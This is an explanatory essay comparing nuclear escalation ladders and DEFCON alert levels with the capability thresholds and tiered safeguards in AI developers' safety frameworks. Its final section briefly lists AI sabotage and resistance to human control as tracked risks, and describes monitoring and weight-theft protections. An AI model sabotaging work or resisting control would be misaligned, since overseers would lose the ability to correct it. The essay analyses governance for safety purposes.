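# Lessons from nuclear escalation ladders for tiered responses to dangerous AI capabilities

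## What are escalation ladders, alert levels and capability thresholds?

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of the steps, or rungs, by which a conflict can intensify. An alert level is a named state of military readiness that requires forces to take set actions. Both became prominent during the Cold War, when American strategists and commanders had to plan for a Soviet nuclear attack that might arrive within half an hour. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers a set response from the company that built it, such as tighter security or a delayed release. AI developers began publishing these thresholds in 2023.

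People use alert levels and capability thresholds to decide in advance how they will respond when a danger grows, because they expect to have little time to decide, or strong reasons to ignore the danger, once it does. An escalation ladder describes how a conflict might develop, without committing anyone to a response.

### How the three differ

An escalation ladder ranks the moves of two or more adversaries. The American strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known one in 1965. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends in "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. In *Back to the Brink*, a study of crises from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), escalation happens when at least one other state considers that a change in a state's behaviour has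 crossed a threshold. A government can therefore escalate without realising it. A firebreak is a line that both sides can see clearly, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, where strategists hope that escalation may stop.

Alert levels rank the readiness of one side's own forces. The American system, DEFCON (short for "defense readiness condition"), dates from 1959 and runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 when war is imminent. Moving to a higher state of alert activates what Smithsonian Magazine calls "a stack of scripted plans". The original purpose of a uniform system was to let the Joint Chiefs of Staff give subordinate commands "timely, accurate and clear direction", according to a memo quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025).

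One side's alert level can also be a rung on the ladder that both sides are climbing, because adversaries watch each other's forces. American leaders knew this. *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, shows that the United States put forces on alert almost routinely in the crises of the 1950s and early 1960s, ostensibly to deter adversaries or support diplomacy. The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, a standard record of conflicts between states, codes a nuclear alert as a display of force, one level below a conventional attack or clash, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a study of how AI language models choose in simulated nuclear crises.

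A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of who the adversary is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the definition used by the AI developer Anthropic: a "prespecified level of AI capability" that, once reached, signals that risk would rise meaningfully if the model stayed under its existing safeguards and that the developer needs to move to a higher standard. A tiered response is a set of safeguards arranged in steps, each tied to a capability threshold.

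Capability thresholds are more like alert levels than escalation ladders, because a developer and a commander both commit their own side to predetermined actions. But a commander raises an alert based on a judgement about what an adversary may be about to do, whereas a developer moves up a tier based on a measurement or estimate of a model's ability, and would have reason to do so even if it had no competitors.

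### Deterrence, warning and the shortage of time

Nuclear deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making it expect unacceptable damage in return. The threat works only if the victim could still retaliate after being hit. According to the Congressional Research Service, American doctrine in the Cold War therefore held that the United States had to be able to retaliate even after a massive Soviet attack with little warning. Bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis, and missile submarines at sea might survive an attack on American territory, but land-based missiles sat in fixed silos that Soviet planners could target. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an advocacy group that wants the land-based missiles taken off high alert, argues that a president would feel less pressure to fire submarine missiles early because they do not share this vulnerability.

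The pressure came from how little time there was to respond. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. In that time, officers have to detect and assess the attack, brief the president on the options, and transmit and carry out the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that this leaves a president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

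Early-warning sensors supply the information. In the early 1960s the United States deployed a chain of radars that gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack, and satellites that could detect launches followed in the early 1970s (National Security Archive, 2019). The present American system relies on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", typically radar and infrared satellites (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time.

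Launch on warning means firing missiles in response to such reports, before any warhead lands. Supporters thought it would help deter attacks on missile silos. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that it would make an attack on American missile fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, since the attacker might destroy only empty silos. Critics worried about launching on a false warning. Government analysts pointed out around 1960 that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought the practice "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, and in 1979 the White House aide William Odom wrote that the warning systems were not good enough to show that the missile fields were under attack.

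The United States kept the option despite these objections. A directive from President Reagan said that the country would not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but also that Soviet planners should remain uncertain about what it would do. Defenders still maintain that a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Documents cannot settle how a person would behave with a plausible warning and a few minutes to judge it. Congress thought the question open enough to request a study of ways to give the president more time. The resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, begins with the fear of a launch on false warning. The National Security Archive has obtained a good deal of the American record, but Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented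 in public sources.

### Frontier models and if-then commitments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, and capable enough that it might pose a severe risk to public safety. Developers look for such risks with dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model has particular harmful knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack.

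Their safeguards fall into two groups. Release safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. For example, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests or monitors what people ask. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model privately and undo its training to refuse, so even good release safeguards offer little protection if security is poor.

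An if-then commitment links capability tests to safeguards, in the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, or we delay". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is the standard introduction to the idea. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and writes as an advocate for it. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

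Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He had in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. He suggested that "substantial" mean a chance above 10 percent.

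Under the "then" part, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the threshold is near.

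Nobody can directly test whether a model would enable novices to build and release a weapon. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, tell them to try, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Researchers can approximate this by setting participants laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the future model to learn where novices get stuck, then build quicker tests from the transcripts. The most common method in 2024 was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was cheaper still. A model that did badly on these was unlikely to be a useful adviser on weapons.

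A good score on such an easy test proves much less. The model may have memorised similar questions, and answering questions is easier than guiding a project. Testers can also underestimate a model, which may do better with different prompts, more training or better tools. Karnofsky proposed a buffer, in which the developer acts when a model seems to be getting close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has reached it. A test designed to detect that earlier point is called an early-warning test.

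When Karnofsky wrote, he judged that even the best models were not close to his threshold, but that judgement was soon out of date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that during 2025 several developers announced either that a new model had set off early-warning alerts or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a capability threshold. They applied stronger safeguards without waiting for certainty, a step known as precautionary activation. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Most of these frameworks are voluntary and give if-then commitments a central role.

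### Why people compare the two fields

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is older and much broader than these commitments. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and the competition between the United States and China over AI reminds many people of the Cold War arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) systematically reviews how scholars have used the comparison. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case, or that made no recommendations.

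Hatz sorted the remaining forty-three works into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Many of the works acknowledge large differences between the nuclear and AI fields. Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can still be useful, because people use it for more than copying institutions. It also supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows what failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

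Hatz's selection rules favour writers who drew lessons from the nuclear case, so her review is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of whether it is sound. The review also contains little about alert levels. Her listed search terms include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and the name of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the literature she found is mostly about treaties, regulators and deterrence.

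*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is one of the 43 works and borrows the escalation ladder itself. It proposes that rival states deter one another from a dash for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The steps rise from espionage and covert sabotage to large-scale attacks on data centres, and the paper recommends that governments make the order clear in advance to limit misunderstandings. Because the steps are moves between adversaries, this is a ladder in the strict sense, unlike a company's safeguard tiers, even when people describe both as "levels".

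### What is at issue

Four problems from nuclear history are relevant to tiered responses to dangerous AI: ambiguous thresholds, false alarms, signals to rivals, and alerts that increase the danger.

A threshold has to mean the same thing to everyone who acts on it, but even specialists with time to think disagree about how to order the steps. The disputes dataset places a nuclear alert below a conventional attack, while Kahn placed conventional war below nuclear threats. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* takes no position on which of those two is more escalatory. AI developers face the same difficulty with phrases like "substantial chance" and "catastrophically damaging", which someone has to turn into test results.

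Sensors and tests are sometimes wrong. A false alarm reports an attack or a threshold crossing that has not happened, and a missed crossing is a real crossing that goes unreported. A false alarm in a missile-warning centre could have led to an irreversible launch within minutes. A false alarm about an AI model causes expense and delay, but the developer can lift the extra safeguards later. Caution is therefore easier to justify with AI, though a company that wants to avoid delay may still set its alarm level too high and miss a real crossing.

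Rivals also have to interpret changes in alert level. In 2022, days after threatening anyone who interfered with his invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin put Russian strategic forces on "special combat readiness", and foreign governments had to judge whether he was preparing to act or trying to frighten them. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* includes this episode alongside the threats of the 1950s. Similarly, when an AI developer announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold, competitors learn that the capability is within reach, and outsiders may wonder whether the announcement is a warning or an advertisement.

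Finally, precautions can create danger. In 1959 Canadian officials grew anxious that flights by nuclear-armed American bombers, meant to keep forces ready, might trigger the war they were supposed to deter. The risk is greater with interacting alerts, in which each side raises its alert level in response to the other's. AI commitments could also interact, but in a way that weakens safeguards. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments might contain an escape clause, allowing a developer to stop complying if someone outside the commitments came close to building a more capable model. If two developers had such clauses and each doubted that the other was keeping its word, they could give each other a reason to drop their safeguards.

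## How were nuclear ladders and alert levels meant to work?

Strategists drew escalation ladders to show leaders that they had options between backing down and all-out nuclear war. Officers wrote alert levels so that a single order from Washington would produce the same state of readiness in every command that received it.

### Kahn's forty-four rungs

Herman Kahn began as a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and moved from weapons design to war games and scenarios. He became notorious for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which argued that a country could fight and win a nuclear war. Yet he still wrote in that book as though escalation would probably get out of control, according to a profile in the British magazine Prospect. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without war, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation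 step by step, at least in its early stages. Kahn set out his ladder in *On Escalation* (1965).

Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, separated by six thresholds. He used "central" for attacks on the superpowers' homelands and "exemplary" for attacks meant to make a point. A "counterforce" attack targets the enemy's weapons, and a "countercity" attack targets its cities.

| Group and rungs | Sample rungs | Threshold above the group |
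|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring (1–3) | Diplomatic gestures (2); solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises (4–9) | Show of force (5); dramatic military confrontations (9) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises (10–20) | Super-ready status (11); large conventional war (12); barely nuclear war (15) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises (21–25) | Local nuclear war to set an example (21); evacuation of about 70 percent of city dwellers (25) | Central sanctuary |
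| Exemplary central attacks (26–31) | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior (26); exemplary attacks on population (29) | Central war |
| Military central wars (32–37) | Formal declaration of general war (32); slow-motion counterforce war (34) | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars (38–44) | Slow-motion countercity war (39); spasm war (44) | None |

A high military alert has its own rung, "super-ready status", just below large conventional war. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Prospect interviewed, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons above rung 15, where they are first used.

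Kahn placed that first use below the "no nuclear use" threshold because both sides would presumably accept a "barely nuclear" war as "an accident or limited episode". To him, a threshold depended on how the two governments understood an act, so a nuclear explosion that both preferred to overlook might not count as crossing the threshold.

Kahn also compared escalation to a lift in a seven-floor department store, where each floor offers options of varying intensity. Unlike a ladder, this image distinguishes doing more of the same from moving to a different kind of conflict. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College who used to work at US Strategic Command, gives an example from the war in Ukraine. He would hardly call it escalation if Russia flew more air sorties, but he would see a Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine as a move to another floor.

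Leaders could also move down the ladder. Kahn thought this was harder, because one side can start a quarrel alone but an agreement usually takes two. He added that de-escalation need not be friendly. For example, after defeating France in 1940, Hitler avoided provoking the British in the hope of weakening their will to fight on.

### A generator of scenarios

In a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn called the ladder a "methodological device" that gave strategists a convenient list of options. It showed many paths between a low-level crisis and all-out war, none of them "necessarily or inexorably to be followed", and he did not predict that a real crisis would follow the rungs in order. Elsewhere he described the ladder as a metaphor, a teaching aid and a "scenario generator".

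Kahn's reason for wanting such a generator appears in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (Kahn, 1963), a report he edited for the Pentagon's research directorate. In it he recalled "more or less formal polls" of American analysts about how a nuclear war might begin. Most thought the most likely start was an unintended war arising from a very tense crisis. A calculated Soviet attack with no preceding crisis came fifth of six. Yet Kahn estimated that in the 1950s about 90 percent of professional attention went to that kind of attack, and almost none to wars that grew out of a crisis. He partly credited scenarios and war games with correcting this. The percentages are one participant's impression, but Kahn's complaint was specifically that experts were neglecting the dangers they themselves thought most likely.

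Kahn also proposed eight measures of how escalatory an act is, which Krepon (2009) lists in *Herman Kahn*. They include the damage done, the precedents broken, the resolve or recklessness shown, the threat perceived and the apparent closeness to all-out war. A harmless nuclear explosion over the ocean would break a major precedent, while a long conventional battle might do great damage without breaking much precedent. The order of the rungs therefore depends on how much weight the ladder's maker gives to each measure.

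### Escalation dominance

Kahn also used the ladder to describe escalation dominance, the capacity, other things being equal, to enjoy a marked military advantage in some region of the ladder. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning 2022 student essay by Lo, Ng and Lo, explains that different rungs call on different capabilities, so a state may be strong in nuclear war but weak in border skirmishes. Suppose two rivals are evenly matched in conventional fighting and in all-out nuclear war, but only one has accurate short-range nuclear weapons. The rival without them has a reason to keep any conflict out of the region where those weapons matter, and may concede a dispute to do so.

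A gap in the ladder could be as damaging as a weakness. The Eisenhower administration had threatened to answer even a conventional Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. Kennedy's officials doubted that this threat would deter small moves. They worried most about a blockade of Berlin, which they feared would leave them few options short of nuclear war. Their policy of flexible response, which Lo and colleagues describe as creating new steps, modernised conventional equipment, improved airlift and added short-range nuclear weapons.

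In a book published after his death, Kahn argued that the United States should ensure that Soviet leaders would always prefer conciliation to further conflict. This standard required far more than the ability to destroy Soviet society in retaliation, but he thought it necessary because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe as well as itself.

Freedman points out that escalation dominance leaves the next move to the weaker side, which must decide whether to risk escalating. If it does, a government that expected its advantage to end the crisis would have to fight at the level it had only meant to threaten.

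### Schelling's slope

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked with Kahn at RAND, gave a different account of why a crisis puts pressure on governments. He argued that if both sides can destroy each other, an adversary may reasonably doubt a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately over a limited dispute, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A threat to do something that might lead to war through panic, a false alarm or a failure of communications is easier to believe, because the government can carry it out and will probably survive.

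In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance". A side makes this threat by deliberately creating a risk of war that it "does not completely control". He compared the adversaries in a crisis to two people roped together, descending a curved slope above a chasm. The slope gets steeper with each step, and neither knows exactly how likely they are to slip. Either can put pressure on the other by moving closer to the edge, even though a fall would kill both.

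The risk of disaster accumulates with each step in a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that each step carries a 2 percent chance of disaster if the earlier steps have passed safely. The chance of getting through ten steps safely is then 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of disaster. A leader who would never accept an 18 percent risk at the outset might still take all ten steps, because each decision seems to carry a risk of only 2 percent.

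A constant 2 percent risk per step understates the danger of Schelling's slope, where the risk grows with each step. If the risk rises by one percentage point per step, from 1 percent at the first to 10 percent at the tenth, the total risk is about 43 percent, and roughly two-thirds of it comes from the last five steps.

The increase in risk with each step also determines which side gives way. If one government cares enough about the dispute to accept a 3 percent chance of disaster in a single step, and its rival would accept 6 percent, the first government stops when the next step carries a 4 percent chance, even if it has the stronger forces. By then, the earlier steps have already exposed both to a total risk of about 6 percent. Real leaders cannot do this calculation because nobody can tell them the odds. If both governments underestimate how quickly the risk rises, they may go much further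 than either intended.

Kahn accepted much of this. He too wrote of a "competition in risk-taking" and thought that fear of the other side's overreaction did more to deter escalation than the drawbacks of the step itself. He also admitted that nobody knew how likely things were to go wrong.

Kahn and Schelling disagreed about the role of control. Kahn argued that if nuclear powers had reliable command systems and understood how to fight with restraint, they would probably become extremely cautious after a nuclear exchange and avoid responding blindly. Schelling thought the threat works because control might be lost, so a crisis in which every weapon and officer could be relied on would frighten an adversary less. Measures that make forces safer may therefore also weaken threats, and a government has to balance the two. According to the history of nuclear threats published by the Arms Control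 Association, fear of accidents and miscalculation pushed both Kennedy and Khrushchev towards a settlement in 1962, which gives Schelling some support.

### What critics said about ladders

A ladder helps in a crisis only if the other side recognises its rungs. Krepon, an arms control specialist, thought the Cold War literature was deeply flawed because it presumed that Soviet commanders would respect the rungs. Evidence that emerged after the Cold War showed that they would not have. The historian Beatrice Heuser similarly objects that leaders routinely expect an adversary to read their signals correctly, though the Cold War record gives them little reason to.

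Kahn recognized that the Soviet Union might not share the American ladder, and his book included a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. But an American president who knew that the ladders differed would still have to guess where the Soviet rungs were.

NATO allies disagreed about the escalation ladder. Kevin Tebbit, who worked on British nuclear policy during the Cold War, recalls that he and his colleagues mocked it as "99 steps to Armageddon". Britain and France did not have the weapons to go through so many steps. Britain had a simpler plan. If NATO territory was about to be overrun, it would use a shorter-range nuclear weapon to show that a strategic attack might follow, and hope that the adversary stopped. The ladder's middle rungs also worried Europeans because they raised the possibility of a nuclear war fought in Europe that spared the United States.

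Either side can also skip steps. In *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), the American political scientist Richard Smoke studied wars fought before nuclear weapons existed, including the Crimean War and the Spanish Civil War. He treated escalation as crossing a conspicuous limit on the war being fought. On this view, each war's limits depend on its geography, its weapons and what the two sides have done so far, so a standard list will miss many of them.

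Lo and colleagues found similar gaps in Kahn's list. It has no rung for border skirmishes, because the Soviet Union and the United States had no long land border. Its "show of force" rung is vague enough to cover anything from sponsored terrorism to an artillery duel. They mainly criticize Kahn for never explaining how rungs appear or disappear.

India and Pakistan, for example, each changed the escalation ladder during their conflict. After terrorists linked to Pakistan attacked the Indian parliament in 2001, India took so long to mobilise that Pakistan had time to prepare and other governments had time to intervene. Indian planners then developed a doctrine of quick strikes, limited enough to deny Pakistan a reason to use nuclear weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, which many observers read as an attempt to add a nuclear rung low enough to deter even those strikes.

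*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a government takes an intended action without realizing that its adversary will regard it as crossing a line. It is accidental when the action itself was unintended, as when a pilot bombs the wrong target. Kahn's ladder is most useful for deliberate escalation, because it lists options that someone might choose. It helps much less with inadvertent escalation, since an officer may not know that a line exists.

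The last objection is about the people making the choices. Krepon doubted that rational calculation would survive the first use of nuclear weapons. Post, drawing on his time at Strategic Command, warns that leaders sometimes believe they can predict how violent a conflict will become at its worst, but have less control than they think.

Kahn answered that people could learn. He asked lecture audiences what an American president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. Around 1960, the great majority expected some kind of large or all-out response without further communication with Moscow. By 1965, the overwhelming majority said the president would get on the hotline. This is decent evidence that educated opinion had changed, but weak evidence of how a president would act with a few minutes to decide after a real attack. Kahn acknowledged that people had so little experience of nuclear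 war that many concepts about it had to rest on abstract analysis.

Kahn's caveats are a better defense of his book than of the ways people used it. Freedman considers the ladder "too neat" and, without Kahn's explanations, potentially "dangerously misleading". Kahn himself relied heavily on the ladder when he made escalation dominance a standard for how many weapons the United States should buy. If the rungs are only a metaphor, an advantage on some of them is a poor reason to expect a real adversary to give in.

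### Why the Joint Chiefs created DEFCON

Every American command had to understand the alert levels, although an adversary did not need to. In the late 1950s the commands lacked this shared understanding because their readiness conditions differed. A declassified history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, records the concern that this could have caused "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved a uniform system on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces this reform to communication mix-ups in an air-defence exercise called Top Hand.

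NORAD's readiness states, for example, did not match the new DEFCON scale. Its own regulation had only three: normal, increased and maximum readiness. "Normal" covered both DEFCON 5 and DEFCON 4. "Increased" covered both DEFCON 3 and DEFCON 2, with four numbered conditions to tell them apart. Because NORAD answered to two governments, the Joint Chiefs let it keep these states for a time and translate them into DEFCON levels when reporting to them. In January 1960 NORAD asked the Canadian chiefs of staff to approve the American levels.

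Each level also had a name for use in exercises. The names, from DEFCON 5 down to DEFCON 1, were Fade Out, Double Take, Round House, Fast Pace and Cocked Pistol. Another state, called Defense Emergency, lay beyond the five levels.

A common scale still depended on people knowing what each level required. In January 1991, just before the war with Iraq, the captain of the battleship *Wisconsin* announced over the loudspeaker that the ship was at DEFCON 2. According to a reporter on board, one officer picked up a spy novel to find out what that meant.

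### Who could change the level

The White House and the Joint Chiefs could order a change in alert level worldwide, for one branch of the armed forces or for one region. Smithsonian magazine counts only four worldwide changes and at least a dozen limited ones since 1959, including some that commanders imposed on individual units. In August 1976, for example, the Ford administration raised the level for American forces in Korea after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers.

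The Joint Chiefs of Staff's emergency procedures (1979) set out the chain of command, which ran from the president to the secretary of defense, and through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders of the major commands. The government has removed most details of the alert system from the released text.

Under an agreement of October 1959, the American and Canadian military chiefs had to consult their political leaders and agree before raising NORAD's readiness during international tension, when "factors of overriding political significance" were involved. If they authorised an increase, they also had to agree whether to announce it and in what words. The two governments already expected other countries to notice an alert.

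Commands could be at different levels at the same time. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4 rather than the peacetime level of 5. During the Cuban Missile Crisis it went to DEFCON 2, while the worldwide alert stopped at 3. Each level had a fixed set of actions, but commanders could, within limits, take extra measures for readiness and defence.

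### What each level required

The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) published a September 1964 SAC checklist, the first fully declassified account of the command's actions at each alert level. The checklist belonged to the 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing in Kansas, which had Atlas nuclear missiles and aircraft for locating enemy radar and other electronic signals. The wing distributed it so that the people who would launch these forces "will readily understand their tasks".

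| Level | What SAC did in 1964 |
|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Continued normal peacetime operations. |
| DEFCON 4 | Increased intelligence work and security, and prepared for a possible move to a higher level. |
| DEFCON 3 | Assembled the battle staff at each base and got plans ready for dispersing aircraft. Kept flights within four hours of base. Worked around the clock to put more missiles on alert. Launched airborne command posts and radio relay aircraft. |
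| DEFCON 2 | Readied the entire force immediately. Recalled people from leave, confined the first wave of crews to base and stopped nearly all other flying. Gave crews folders with their routes and targets. Cleared missile sites of everyone except launch crews. |
| DEFCON 1 | Sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, then shut them down and wait on board. Put missile crews at their consoles and brought launch generators on line. |

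A variant called DEFCON 1M went further and took missiles through the countdown to the last point at which crews could hold them.

At each alert level, forces did some of the preparation that the next level would require. Battle staffs got dispersal plans ready at DEFCON 3, and bomber crews studied their targets at DEFCON 2, to save minutes after an order to launch. SAC had wanted about a third of its aircraft, and later half, to be able to take off within 30 minutes of notice. When the Soviet Union acquired ballistic missiles, SAC cut the limit to 15 minutes, about as much warning as the new radars could give.

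The higher alert levels used up capacity that Strategic Air Command (SAC) needed in normal times. At DEFCON 2, SAC cancelled leave and most training flights. At DEFCON 1, commanders had to be able to keep aircraft ready to go, with crews sitting in them, "for an indefinite period of time".

None of the levels gave anyone permission to attack. SAC used one family of coded messages, "Blue Dot," for preparation, including changes of DEFCON, and a separate family, "Red Dot," to launch the forces and send them to war. Even the first Red Dot message only ordered the bombers on daily alert to take off and circle at a set point. They could go on to their targets only if they received another message, Red Dot 4, sent once the president and the secretary of defense had decided to attack. Missiles had no such waiting point, so for them Red Dot 4 was the order to launch.

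The waiting bombers were also meant as a signal, which connects the alert system to Kahn's ladder. In a crisis that grew gradually, planners expected the Soviet leadership to see the circling aircraft, conclude that the United States was serious and back down. The same flight could therefore be a precaution against surprise attack or a threat, and one wing's checklist cannot show whether Soviet officers could have told which it was.

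### The Paris alert of May 1960

The United States first used the DEFCON system within seven months of introducing it. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, two weeks before the American, Soviet, British and French leaders were to meet in Paris. According to the Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced American spying and walked out on the first day of the summit.

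Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates testified that he ordered the alert before the walkout, although histories usually describe it as a response to the walkout. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960), he said that by the night of Sunday 15 May the Americans already knew roughly what Khrushchev would say the next morning. At about midnight Gates asked for "a quiet increase in command readiness", particularly in communications, and without public notice if possible. He told President Eisenhower and the secretary of state beforehand, but no one consulted the National Security Council.

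Gates gave the senators two reasons. He wanted to check that he, the president and the secretary of state could reach their forces while all three were overseas. He also wanted commanders to be more alert, so that they could move to a higher state "promptly and convincingly" if the situation got worse. He insisted that the measure was neither offensive nor defensive, and that it recalled nobody from leave and moved no forces.

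The alert was, however, a move from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3. The Joint Chiefs turned the request into instructions, and Gates admitted that some commands "went further" in carrying them out than he had anticipated. The alert also did not stay quiet, and public speculation led Gates to explain it to a Senate committee within three weeks.

Gates did not say what the commands had done or why. The design of the DEFCON system may explain their response. Each level is a package of actions, and an official who orders a level gets all of them, plus whatever commanders choose to add. In SAC's 1964 version, DEFCON 3 included tighter base security, extra missiles on alert and command aircraft in the air. If the 1960 plans were similar, the level Gates ordered involved much more than the communications test he wanted. He told the committee that he would take exactly the same action in similar circumstances.

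## How do AI developers tie safeguards to capabilities?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, followed the same principle as DEFCON by giving each level of capability its own package of safeguards. The company has since dropped fixed packages for future models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still use named levels, but senior staff decide much of the response when a model reaches one.

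### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels before 2026

Anthropic called its packages of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model that reached a higher capability level needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

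The policy required testers to assess models at least every three months. Their tests had to trigger while a model was still well short of the threshold, with a safety margin of a factor of six in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency.

Anthropic later changed both rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to show the sixfold margin. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to test often rather than test better. It also dropped the fixed margin because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

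The same revision narrowed the term ASL, which had covered both models and safeguards, to mean only a group of safeguards. This let Anthropic match its precautions to a particular dangerous ability instead of upgrading everything for a whole class of models.

ASL-3, the level above the one then in use, had separate standards for deployment and security. The deployment plans had four layers: control over who gets access, automatic filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring by more capable models, and rapid fixes when someone gets around the safeguards. The security plans included requiring several people to authorise access to the model weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. An inspector with access could have checked whether each measure was in place.

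In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to have tests for the next level ready by the time it developed models at the current level. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to a threshold in biology but far from one in AI research. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy and removed its pledge to pause.

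Anthropic still uses ASLs to label the protections on existing models. For future capabilities, it found a list of controls "overly rigid" and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This avoids the problem Thomas Gates had with the 1960 alert, since nobody has to carry out a package of measures that does not suit the situation. But people may reasonably disagree about whether a safety argument is strong enough, whereas a base commander in 1964 could compare what his crews had done with SAC's checklist. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

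### The frameworks in force

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tracked | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; resistance to human control |
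| Thresholds | Four, each with its own description | "High" and "Critical" in each category | "Critical capability levels" in each category |
| What reports a crossing | Expert judgement of tests and other evidence, with no test fixed in advance | Automated tests with trigger scores, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests that trip below the critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Company governance bodies |
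| What must follow | A published analysis of the risk, alongside the safeguards in the company's plan | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | A reasoned case for safety before release, and tighter security for the weights |
| What the company publishes | A Risk Report every three to six months, and updates on some individual models | Test results and safeguards with major releases | Reports on individual models |

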